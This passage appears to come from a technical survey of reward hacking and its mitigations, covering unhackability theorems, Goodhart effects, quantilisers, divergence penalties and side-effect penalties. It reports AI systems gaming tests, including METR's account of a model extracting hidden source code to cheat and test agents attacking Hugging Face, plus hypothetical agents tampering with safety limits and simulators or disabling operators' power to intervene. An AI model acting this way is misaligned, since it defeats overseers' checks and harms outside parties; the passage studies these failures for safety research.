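Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in every environment. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof is short if the agent may pick a policy at random at the start and stick to it. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. Then some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. Consider an agent that follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the value of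 this mixture rises steadily from lowest to highest under both rewards. Any other policy π therefore ties with the mixture at some λ = α on the true reward and at some λ = β on the proxy. If α is less than β, the mixture with λ halfway between α and β beats π on the true reward and loses to it on the proxy, so the rewards are hackable. If α is greater than β, the same mixture does the reverse. So α and β must be equal for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

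For agents that choose afresh in each state, the argument uses the same fact that made the radio station's Markov reward fail, which is that a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards. The weights are how often the policy takes each action in each state. If each policy is a point with these frequencies as its coordinates, its value under each reward increases fastest in one fixed direction. Unless the directions for the two rewards coincide, some small step raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. If the set of policies has room to move in every direction, it includes a policy at the end of that step. Considering only policies that come close to the highest proxy score, or only those that nearly always take one particular action in each state, doesn't help, because those sets still have room to move.

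Skalse and colleagues state that when there are finitely many policies, there is always an informative proxy that is unhackable without matching the true ranking exactly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by requiring that the policies' points not all lie on one line. With just two policies, whose points always lie on one line, a proxy can only rank them as the true reward does, reverse that ranking or score them equally. The same paper proves a similar impossibility result for agents that plan with an inaccurate model of the world, where restricting the agent to finitely many policies doesn't guarantee an exception. The finite-policy theorem is also of limited help to a designer who can't write down the true reward, because its proof builds the proxy by gradually altering the true reward until two policies tie.

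Hackability is a very strict test. A dishwashing reward counts as hackable simply because a robot could in principle abandon the dishes and solve climate change, although no amount of training on dishes would lead it to do so. Skalse and colleagues give this example themselves and note that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the test too restrictive. They start from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under ordinary behaviour and ask whether the correlation breaks down when an agent optimises the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the original definition but applies it to only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy for a repaired proxy. It shows that the repaired proxy and the true reward never rank these two policies in opposite orders.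 This guarantee is much weaker, but it covers the change the designer intends to make.

### Leaving out what is hard to measure

A hackable proxy could mislead an agent, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies conditions under which a proxy must do so. In the paper's model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point one can increase only if another falls. The person gives a robot a proxy that includes fewer than L attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase the proxy's value.

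"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content. Its owners care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100 because users have limited attention. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16, and none can fall below 0. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts attention towards these two, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes are 5. But the proxy keeps rising until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are 0. Utility is then about 14.1, less than at the start.

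If optimisation settles down, every attribute that the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to raise something that the proxy counts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any such proxy eventually brings utility below any given level if two conditions hold. First, however low a level of utility we choose, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to states that are either impossible or below that level. (Formally, for every number u, the feasible states with a utility of at least u must form a compact set.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum. If the first condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy can be optimised in a way that avoids this result.

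The first condition holds if, for example, utility and resource use are each a sum of separate terms for the attributes, raising any attribute by one unit always uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the benefit per unit of resources keeps falling towards zero as the attribute grows. Suppose engagement and well-being can add up to at most 10, and a level s of either contributes −2⁻ˢ to utility. At 5 each, utility is about −0.06. If the robot maximises engagement alone, utility ends at about −32 when well-being can fall to −5, and at about −1,024 when it can fall to −10. But if utility were engagement plus well-being, the owners could trade one for the other forever and lose nothing.

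Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who can replace the proxy at regular intervals. If the robot may waste resources, this offers no guarantee, because the robot might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone can react. The only safe move is to switch it off at once. If the robot is efficient, the person can choose a proxy consisting of the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement at first add about seven times as much as diversity and well-being, so the original proxy is the right one. When all four reach 5, they add the same amount, and the owners should stop the robot. Utility rises until that point if the robot moves slowly enough. But to know when to stop it, the owners must know how much diversity and well-being are left, and they omitted these from the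 proxy because they were hard to measure.

### Rising scores and falling results

Experiments had shown this pattern before theorists explained it. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent that was supposed to race a boat but instead circled endlessly, collecting bonus items. Skalse and colleagues recount two later studies. Ibarz and others (2018) used reward functions learned for Atari games, while Pan and others (2022) used handmade proxies and found that optimisation led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some runs of both studies, the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, but then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising, so a designer who had stopped watching after the first phase would have thought the proxy sound.

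A simple calculation shows how this can happen with a proxy that is almost always right. Suppose a language model writes n answers to a question, an automatic marker scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest mark. The true quality of an answer is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the marker measures it perfectly, except that one answer in a thousand is worthless but exploits a fault and gets the top mark. The expected quality of the chosen answer is then

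0.999ⁿ × n/(n + 1),

the probability that no answer exploits the fault times the expected quality of the best answer if none does.

| Answers to choose from | Expected true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | less than 0.001 |

The marker is equally accurate in every row. A more thorough search just becomes more likely to find its fault.

Developers of language models often score answers with a reward model, a second model trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which they would prefer. In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how the true score changes as optimisation against such a model increases. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use information theory to derive a formula for this relationship. The formula includes the number of comparisons used to train the reward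 model and how far optimisation moves the language model's answers from the original ones. In their experiments, they replace the people with a "gold" model of 70 billion parameters and train reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its preferences. The formula accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, whether they optimise by choosing the best of several answers or by shifting the probabilities of all answers towards those with higher scores.

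The close fit suggests that over-optimisation is regular enough to plan for, at least in this setting. But the researchers can get the true score from the gold model whenever they want. A developer who wants to satisfy people has no such model to consult, and can't be sure that people's judgements diverge from a reward model's scores in the same way as the larger gold model's do.

### Cheating on tests in 2026

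Test scores are proxies too. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half of the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

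The result depends almost entirely on how one scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it believed that the model's real ability was not far beyond that of other leading systems. It also cautions that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review its post, but it reports that the review did not change its conclusions. A lower measured rate of cheating in a later model could mean that the model cheats less or that it has learned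 to avoid detection.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's automated scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. This account of the motive is tentative because the investigators had to rely heavily on AI systems to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. If it is right, the agents went so far beyond their assigned tasks in pursuit of a score that they harmed an outside company.

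### How much a safe objective has to convey

Neither case was a catastrophe, and developers can usually correct a fault once they know about it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that correcting known faults will not be enough for much more capable agents. They try to calculate how much information about the true objective a proxy must contain to be safe.

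In Marklund and colleagues' model, the true reward r* assigns each outcome a number between −1 and 1. An outcome is a whole sequence of future observations, and its reward doesn't depend on what the agent did to bring it about. They call such rewards consequentialist. The designer gives the agent a proxy r̂ of the same kind, either written by hand or learned from people's choices. The agent knows exactly how likely each outcome is under each policy, and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The designer has to choose the proxy in advance, without knowing which outcomes the environment will allow.

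Marklund and colleagues compare the agent's performance with two baselines. The contemporary value, V₀, is the expected true reward of the best policy one could choose without knowing anything about the particular environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained, random control network falls over and lies on the floor, useless but harmless. The primordial value, V̄, is the expected true reward when a fully informed agent optimises the best reward function one could choose without that knowledge. For example, a superintelligent robot maximising some arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the whole world to produce the right images. Marklund and colleagues expect V̄ to be close to zero and V₀ to be much higher. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†, which lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation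 of the true reward in the primordial case.

One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. V₀ is the value of running the grid as people run it now. An agent that made random changes would do little harm, because the company would almost never accept its code. A very capable agent rewarded for few outages and good simulation results might relax the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that its code still passed. There would be fewer outages but a greater risk of a catastrophic blackout.

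Theorem 1 gives a minimum for the mutual information I(r*; r̂), which is the number of bits of information that the proxy contains about the true reward. If the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, then

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

Here p is the attainability. To find it, take each outcome and ask how likely a fully informed agent would be to bring it about if it tried, averaged over the possible environments. The largest of these probabilities is p. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are:

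D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the baseline term V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01 and the attainability p is one in a million. Then D is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits, and dividing by p gives about 2.3 million bits.

A toy case shows why the two factors multiply. In it, 1% of outcomes are safe, with a reward of 1, and the rest are unsafe, with a reward of 0. The outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, only one of which the environment makes attainable. The designer doesn't know which group this is, but the agent finds out and brings about the outcome in it that the proxy ranks highest. If the proxy contains no information about the true reward, this outcome has a 1% chance of being safe. Raising the chance to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits of information per group on average. Information about one group doesn't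 help with the others, so the proxy in effect has to contain a contingency plan for every group, which takes at least a million times as many bits.

An uninformed policy can still be fairly safe in the toy case, because Marklund and colleagues assume that a random policy is more likely to be safe than a random outcome. This assumption is plausible because most ways of acting achieve very little, as in the examples of the fallen robot and the clumsy programmer.

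The bound in the example, 2.3 million bits, is about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs take up. A person's choice between two given outcomes conveys at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million such choices, which would be expensive but feasible. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But picking out a safe outcome can take far less information than writing one out in full. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about 10 bits are enough to identify a safe one from an agreed list, however long each entry is. The amount approaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare. Marklund and colleagues do not estimate how rare or how attainable safe outcomes are for any real task.

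### Testing the premises

Theorem 1 assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about the others. Real preferences are not independent in this way, since an operator who doesn't want a blackout on Monday doesn't want one on Tuesday either. Theorem 2 allows for some generalisation by sorting the outcomes into known cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and different cells have independent rewards. The bound keeps the same form, but p is now the attainability of the most attainable cell.

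Marklund and colleagues argue that p may be just as small as before. If each policy has a certain outcome, and every outcome in a cell is attainable in exactly the same environments, then the whole cell is no more attainable than any one outcome in it. This holds only if the cells are narrow enough. Suppose one cell contains every future in which the grid runs much as it did last year, and a capable agent could achieve this in 90% of environments. The bound then falls from 2.3 million bits to 2.6 bits. A defender of the argument can reply that these futures do not really form one cell, because in some of them someone has tampered with the safety limits, and the designer would have to separate those from the rest. How finely a designer must divide the outcomes is an empirical question about human values, which the theorem does not answer.

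Both theorems also assume that the true reward is independent of what the environment makes attainable. But people formed their preferences in the actual world, and many value things that already exist in it. An agent that studied its environment closely would also learn a great deal about the people there, but in the model it cannot use this knowledge to improve its objective, because the designer has already fixed the proxy.

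Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually rule out any particular failure after identifying it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to list beforehand. It therefore matters a great deal whether the objective is fixed, because a designer who keeps correcting the agent doesn't need a complete list. But corrections work only if the designer notices each failure before the damage is irreversible and the agent does not interfere.

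Finally, the theorems assume an agent that knows its environment perfectly and finds the policy that is exactly best for the proxy. No real agent can do this in a complicated environment, and the theorems do not establish how close it would have to come before its performance became catastrophic. Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces, but a trained system may not pursue the objective its developers used in training. Developers usually stop training and release a system with fixed parameters, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when such a system is safe. GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour in METR's tests suggests that a finished model may still make a considerable effort to get a high score, though this is far from finding the best possible policy. The theorems also do not cover objectives that judge actions directly, such as a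 reward for imitating people.

### Limited optimisation of a poor proxy

Marklund and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for an agent that optimises only a little. Let P₀ be a distribution that gives equal probability to each of the best uninformed policies. The agent chooses a new distribution P over policies to maximise

λ × (expected proxy reward under P) − D(P ‖ P₀),

where D(P ‖ P₀) measures how far P has moved from P₀. The number λ represents optimisation pressure. At zero, the agent stays with P₀ and achieves V₀. As λ grows, it comes closer to choosing whatever the proxy ranks highest.

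According to Theorem 3, however few bits the designer can convey, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ let the agent achieve more than V₀. The theorem requires only that the policies in P₀ sometimes differ in their true value. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law, because the best amount of optimisation is neither too little nor too much. To prove it, they construct a proxy by multiplying the true reward by a small number η and adding random noise. Since the noise is independent of the true reward, it does not favour bad policies over good ones on average. The expected true reward therefore increases at first as λ rises from zero, at a rate of η times the average variance in true value among the starting policies.

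This gain may be very small. Suppose there are two starting policies, with true values of 0.4 and 0.6, so that V₀ is 0.5 and the variance is 0.01. If η is 0.1, the initial rate is 0.001, and a λ of 0.1 adds only about 0.0001. The theorem also guarantees only that some proxy works, and the one in the proof has errors that are pure noise. If a proxy's errors consistently favour harmful policies, even slight optimisation can make the outcome worse. Even with a suitable proxy, the designer has to choose λ. In the automatic marker example, the user did best with about 30 answers, but calculating that number requires knowing how often the marker fails.

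Marklund and colleagues recommend two ways of reducing the risk. One is to let the agent keep learning what people want while it operates, from their feedback, their answers to its questions and its own observations. The other is to limit its capabilities. Developers of language models already do this when they penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, or stop training early. Quantilisers, which choose at random among high-scoring options instead of always taking the top one, also limit optimisation. All such limits reduce the good an agent can do along with the harm, and Marklund and colleagues regard lowering the risk without this loss as an open problem.

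## Limiting optimisation and side effects

A designer who knows that an objective is missing something, but cannot add it, can still limit how hard the agent pursues the rest. Marklund and colleagues proved that a little optimisation of a poor proxy can help, but did not say how a designer should limit the agent to that amount. The simplest approach is to ask the agent for less.

### Why a target does not restrain an agent

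Suppose an investment fund tells an agent to make a profit of at least £1 million, instead of as much as possible. Accepting the first good-enough option, as Simon's satisficing agents do, saves time but doesn't make the option harmless. Patient trading might meet the target, but so might a plan that makes £50 million by setting off a market crash. Both plans would be good enough, so the agent would carry out whichever it happened to consider first.

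The fund could instead give the agent a bounded utility function, worth 1 if the profit reaches £1 million and 0 otherwise. The agent then gains nothing from a second million, but it still gains from making the first more likely. If patient trading succeeds with probability 0.99, and trading while also disabling the fund's power to intervene succeeds with probability 0.999, the second plan has the higher expected utility. The difference is only 0.009, but the utility function doesn't penalise disabling the fund's power to intervene. Combining the two ideas, by accepting any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, makes both plans acceptable and again leaves the choice to chance. An agent with a target might also build a second agent that maximises profit and give it the job, because that is an effective way to meet almost any target.

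A demanding target can also select for errors in the score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider an agent that picks at random among all options that score above a threshold, where the score is the true value plus an independent error. They prove that if very large errors are common enough compared with very large true values, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of the accepted options back to the average for all options.

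Suppose a plan scores at least t points on merit with probability 2⁻ᵗ, and through a fault in the scoring with probability 1/(1,000t). With a target of 5 points, about 1 plan in 32 qualifies on merit and 1 in 5,000 through a fault, so over 99% of the acceptable plans are good. With a target of 20, about 1 in a million qualifies on merit and 1 in 20,000 through a fault, so about 98% of the acceptable plans are bad. A modest target protects the designer here only because most plans that meet it do so on merit and the agent picks among them at random.

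### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used that observation to design the quantiliser. The designer supplies a base distribution D over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked ones that together hold a fraction q of the probability, and picks one of these at random in proportion to D. When q = 1, the agent imitates D. As q approaches 0, it tends towards choosing the best action to which D gives any probability.

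The proof that this limits the damage is short. Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantiliser takes action a. The actions it keeps have a total probability of q under D, so their probabilities must be divided by q to add up to 1. The actions it discards get 0, and an action on the boundary may get something in between. In every case, as Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states it,

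Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the cost of action a in everything that the utility function leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. Then

expected cost under Q = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ D(a)c(a)/q = (1/q) × expected cost under D.

A quantiliser limits expected cost even if nobody knows the cost function c. Suppose a person doing the job causes an accident of cost 1 with probability 0.001. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 then has an expected cost of at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. It reaches this limit if every action that causes the accident is in the top 1% by expected utility. A maximiser has no such limit, because its best-scoring action might always cause the accident. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) adds that quantilisation is the best of all strategies that keep the cost this low, and that a quantiliser is unlikely to hand over its job to a maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under the base distribution.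 If a person would do it once in a million times, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 does it at most once in 10,000.

The guarantee's usefulness depends on the base distribution. If people would achieve a goal by luck once in a million attempts, such as curing a disease that no laboratory has been able to cure, q has to be around one in a million before the agent achieves it reliably. The agent's expected harm may then be a million times a person's. Quantilisers are therefore most useful for tasks that people already do fairly well and fairly safely.

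A quantiliser's guarantee also depends on the unmeasured part of the objective consisting only of costs. Suppose half of the base actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden cost of 1,000, so that the average is 0. If the harmful half scores higher, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 takes only harmful actions and loses 1,000 each time. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and costs can both be arbitrarily large, imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

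A more practical difficulty arises when harm takes several steps. Suppose a clerk makes ten payments, each with a 10% chance of going to a certain account. One such payment is harmless, but ten would empty the firm's reserves. The clerk pays that account all ten times with probability 10⁻¹⁰. An agent that quantilises each payment separately with q = 0.1 is certain to do so if paying that account always scores highest. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games of this sort. The designer can instead quantilise whole sequences with the same q, which limits the probability of the harmful sequence to at most 10⁻⁹. But a good sequence that needs ten equally unusual choices then becomes just as unlikely.

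Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with faulty scores. In one, a car had to climb out of a valley but was scored on how far to the right it was. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards but was scored on leaning forwards. In the third, an agent played a pinball video game in which it could pile up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. Agents that maximised the score exploited the fault in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilisers. The quantilisers did somewhat worse than plain imitation of the human demonstrations in the valley and at pinball. One quantiliser, with q = 0.01, did much better than imitation, but only in the hopping task. Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. One difference from the theory is that each quantiliser had to learn its behaviour from a limited number of examples,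 and the top 10% of the 380 recorded pinball games is only 38 games.

### Penalties for leaving a base policy

Developers of language models use a related method. They begin with a base policy π₀, a model that already writes reasonable text, and train a new policy π to maximise

(expected proxy reward under π) − β × D(π ‖ π₀),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from earlier and β sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that the reward model is accurate for text like that of the base policy, so a policy that stays close can't stray into the region where the errors are large.

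Unlike a quantiliser, this method puts no firm limit on how much more likely an agent can make an action. The penalty depends on an average, so an agent can make a rare action vastly more likely without raising the average much. Kwa and colleagues show that this matters when the errors in the proxy are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

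Suppose the base policy's proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A new policy raises the probability of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to 0.01, and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward rises by at least about 10, and its divergence from the base policy is about 0.22 bits. If it instead raises the probability of a reward above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 0.00001, the average again rises by about 10, but the divergence is only 0.0004 bits. By aiming for ever rarer and more extreme rewards, the policy can increase its average proxy reward as much as it likes with almost no divergence penalty. Its true value may be no higher, since it behaves like the base policy nearly all the time. With a light tail, where the probability of a reward above t is 2⁻ᵗ, both changes produce a divergence of about 10 bits, so aiming for rarer rewards no longer reduces the penalty.

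Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit. They then examined two publicly available reward models. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and a search for inputs with extreme scores found none high enough to exploit in this way. However, they could search only a tiny part of the possible inputs, and later reward models may differ.

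The theorem about heavy tails shows that bad policies with a small penalty exist, but not that training will find one. A designer can also rule out such policies by capping the score, although this may create a new fault. For example, if a trading agent's daily profit or loss counts for at most £1 million, the agent has no more reason to avoid losing £1 billion than to avoid losing £1 million.

The weaker assumption behind this reassuring result is that errors are independent of true value. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the true score falls under strong optimisation, which would not happen if errors were light-tailed and independent, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true value are related in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption. The result remains benign when the goal and the error jointly follow a normal distribution.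 But the paper also constructs a case with a heavy-tailed error in which optimising the proxy drives the expected value of the goal from above zero down to zero. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the penalty alone cannot explain why current training methods work as well as they do.

### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan derive a different penalty from their definition of reward hacking, which starts from a proxy that works under ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* requires the proxy's correlation r with the true reward to be positive over the situations and actions that a base policy encounters. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times as long as people drive normally. Self-driving cars trained to raise the average speed learned to block the slip roads, so that traffic on the motorway moved freely while everyone else waited.

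The theorem measures every gain over the base policy in standard deviations of the reward concerned:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much more often the new policy enters each situation than the base policy did. It equals the ratio of the two frequencies, averaged over the situations the new policy enters, minus 1. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4, the lower limit is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. Making a rare situation a million times more likely greatly increases χ², because χ² averages the ratio itself, whereas the Kullback–Leibler divergence averages its logarithm.

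The penalty compares the situations that the agent and the base policy reach as well as the choices they make in each one, whereas the usual penalty compares only the choices. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, for example, the proxy gives too much weight to the price of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time makes nearly the same choices as the base policy, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far out of the healthy range.

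The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) in four of the tests. In the chatbot test, the two kinds of penalty are the same because the agent gives only one answer.

| Test | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Usual penalty on choices | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
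| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tried |

The new penalty prevented the collapse every time. It recovered most of what training on the true reward would have achieved for diabetes, but little for the epidemic. These figures somewhat overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because each penalty's strength was chosen to give the highest true reward, which a real designer could not look up. The "true" reward for the chatbot was a larger reward model.

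Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent against the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. This leads to a sharper guarantee:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

For a proxy gain of 1, a correlation of 0.8 and a χ² of 1, it guarantees a true gain of 0.8 instead of 0.5. In five test environments, Liu and colleagues report better worst-case rewards than the earlier method, as expected since they trained for the worst case. The average reward was also higher, and varied less, over a wide range of correlations, which is more informative. Neither guarantee applies to a policy that enters situations the base policy never visits, where the true reward could be anything. A designer who can't evaluate the true reward also has to guess the correlation r.

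### Penalties on side effects

All these methods need a base policy worth staying close to. When there is none, a designer can instead let the agent act freely but penalise it for changing things that the task does not require it to change. Work on such penalties began with small grid worlds. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which charges the agent for putting states of the world out of reach. Write R(x; s) for how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, from 0 for impossible to 1 for immediate. If the world is now in state x and would have been in state x′ had the agent done nothing, the penalty is

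the average over all states s of max(R(x′; s) − R(x; s), 0).

In a standard test, an agent that takes the shortest route to its goal pushes a box into a corner and can never retrieve it. States with the box elsewhere can then no longer be reached, so an agent penalised heavily enough for making states unreachable takes a longer route that leaves the box movable.

Attainable utility preservation, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, set out the formula. The designer picks some auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, R_N, which need not have anything to do with the task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most discounted reward of kind i that the agent could go on to collect after taking action a in state s, and let a₀ be the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximises

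R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, a₀).

Suppose a cleaning robot can reach a spill by knocking over a vase, for a reward of 1, or by going round it, for 0.8. There are two auxiliary rewards, one for polishing the floor and one for arranging flowers. After doing nothing, they are worth 6 and 4. Breaking the vase reduces the flower reward's value to 0, so the penalty is 4/10 = 0.4. Going round delays polishing and reduces that reward's value to 5.5, so the penalty is 0.5/10 = 0.05. With λ = 1, the robot scores 0.6 for breaking the vase and 0.75 for going round, so it goes round. With λ below about 0.57, it breaks the vase.

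The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. It therefore penalises an agent for acquiring money or control over other machines, which would help it do better at many goals, including ones nobody gave it. In 2020 Turner and colleagues tried the method in large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where the effects of an agent's actions can spread. With a single randomly generated auxiliary goal, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many of the side effects that an unpenalised agent caused.

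Overman and Bayati list three weaknesses of the method. It requires computing the best attainable reward for every auxiliary goal, which bounded agents cannot do. It provides no principle for choosing λ, and it gives no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm.

Overman and Bayati's version replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from any available overseers, such as smaller language models, and measures how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for a cautious default. After each action, the system adds η(ℓ − α) to λ, where ℓ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it did not, α is the rate of harm that the designer will tolerate, and η is a step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 1, a harmful action raises λ by 0.95 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.05, so λ stays level when one action in 20 does harm. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm cannot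 exceed α, even if an adversary picks the situations, provided the default is safe enough. In tests on software repairs and on text-based games with many opportunities for unethical behaviour, the observed rates closely matched the targets.

This solves the problem of choosing λ for harms that are visible soon after the action and that the designer can tolerate occasionally. It does not help with effects that appear years later, or with a first mistake that leaves no chance to correct it. The default of doing nothing is also unsafe for some robots, such as one driving a car at speed, though it is safe for a robot in a kitchen.

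*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers on language model agents have mostly looked for side effects when testing finished agents. The paper instead tries to prevent side effects during training, by teaching small models from examples of what not to do. However, none of the trained versions learned to ask which contact the user meant when a task left this unclear.

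### Low impact by whose standard?

Stuart Armstrong, who has worked on several such measures, objects that "low impact" is meaningless until someone specifies which changes matter. He imagines a machine with four possible outputs. Three turn on a green, red or blue light, and its designers cannot remember whether the fourth turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war. Starting a war is plainly not low-impact and turning on a yellow light seems harmless, but starting the war becomes the cautious choice under a utility function that gives +100 if the room has no yellow light in it for the next hour and an unimaginably large negative number if it has one.

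It is a stupid utility function, as Armstrong says, but a measure that treats all utility functions alike has to include it. The designer must therefore exclude it, which takes some knowledge of what people care about. Appeals to irreversibility face the same problem. A broken vase cannot be restored, but neither can the pattern of air currents in the room, which the agent disturbs whenever it moves. A penalty that protects vases and ignores air relies on its designer's view that vases matter more, even if that view is only implicit in how the designer described the states.

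One reply is that the example concerns changes in utility, while attainable utility preservation measures changes in what an agent can achieve. A nuclear war reduces the ability to achieve nearly every goal, whereas a yellow light affects only goals about yellow lights. With a broad set of auxiliary goals on comparable scales, the war gets by far the larger penalty. This is a good answer to the example, but the designer still has to choose the goals and their scales. If the set includes the strange utility function without scaling down its huge number, the light again gets the larger penalty.

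Others accept the formal argument but doubt its importance. Theorems showing that no method works for every conceivable case apply to many problems that engineers solve well enough in practice. A system that had learned to describe the world roughly as people do would be unlikely to treat a yellow light as supremely important. This reasoning may justify ordinary confidence in a design, but it could not justify confidence that the chance of error is below one in a billion. How much confidence is enough depends on what the agent can do.

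Armstrong grants that saying which side effects matter is easier than specifying everything people value. People with opposing politics and moral views can agree that a cleaning robot should avoid breaking the vase but may disturb the air currents. They agree less when the task has far-reaching effects. For example, an agent that distributes bed nets will change the size of later generations, and a designer who wants to penalise its side effects must first decide whether to count that change as one.

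## Learning the objective from people who are themselves bounded

A designer who cannot write down an objective can have the agent learn it from what people do, how they answer questions and which rewards they write for the agent. But these people cannot compute every consequence either, so the agent has to judge how much of their behavior reflects what they want and how much reflects what they failed to foresee.

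### Why a utility function may have to be learnt

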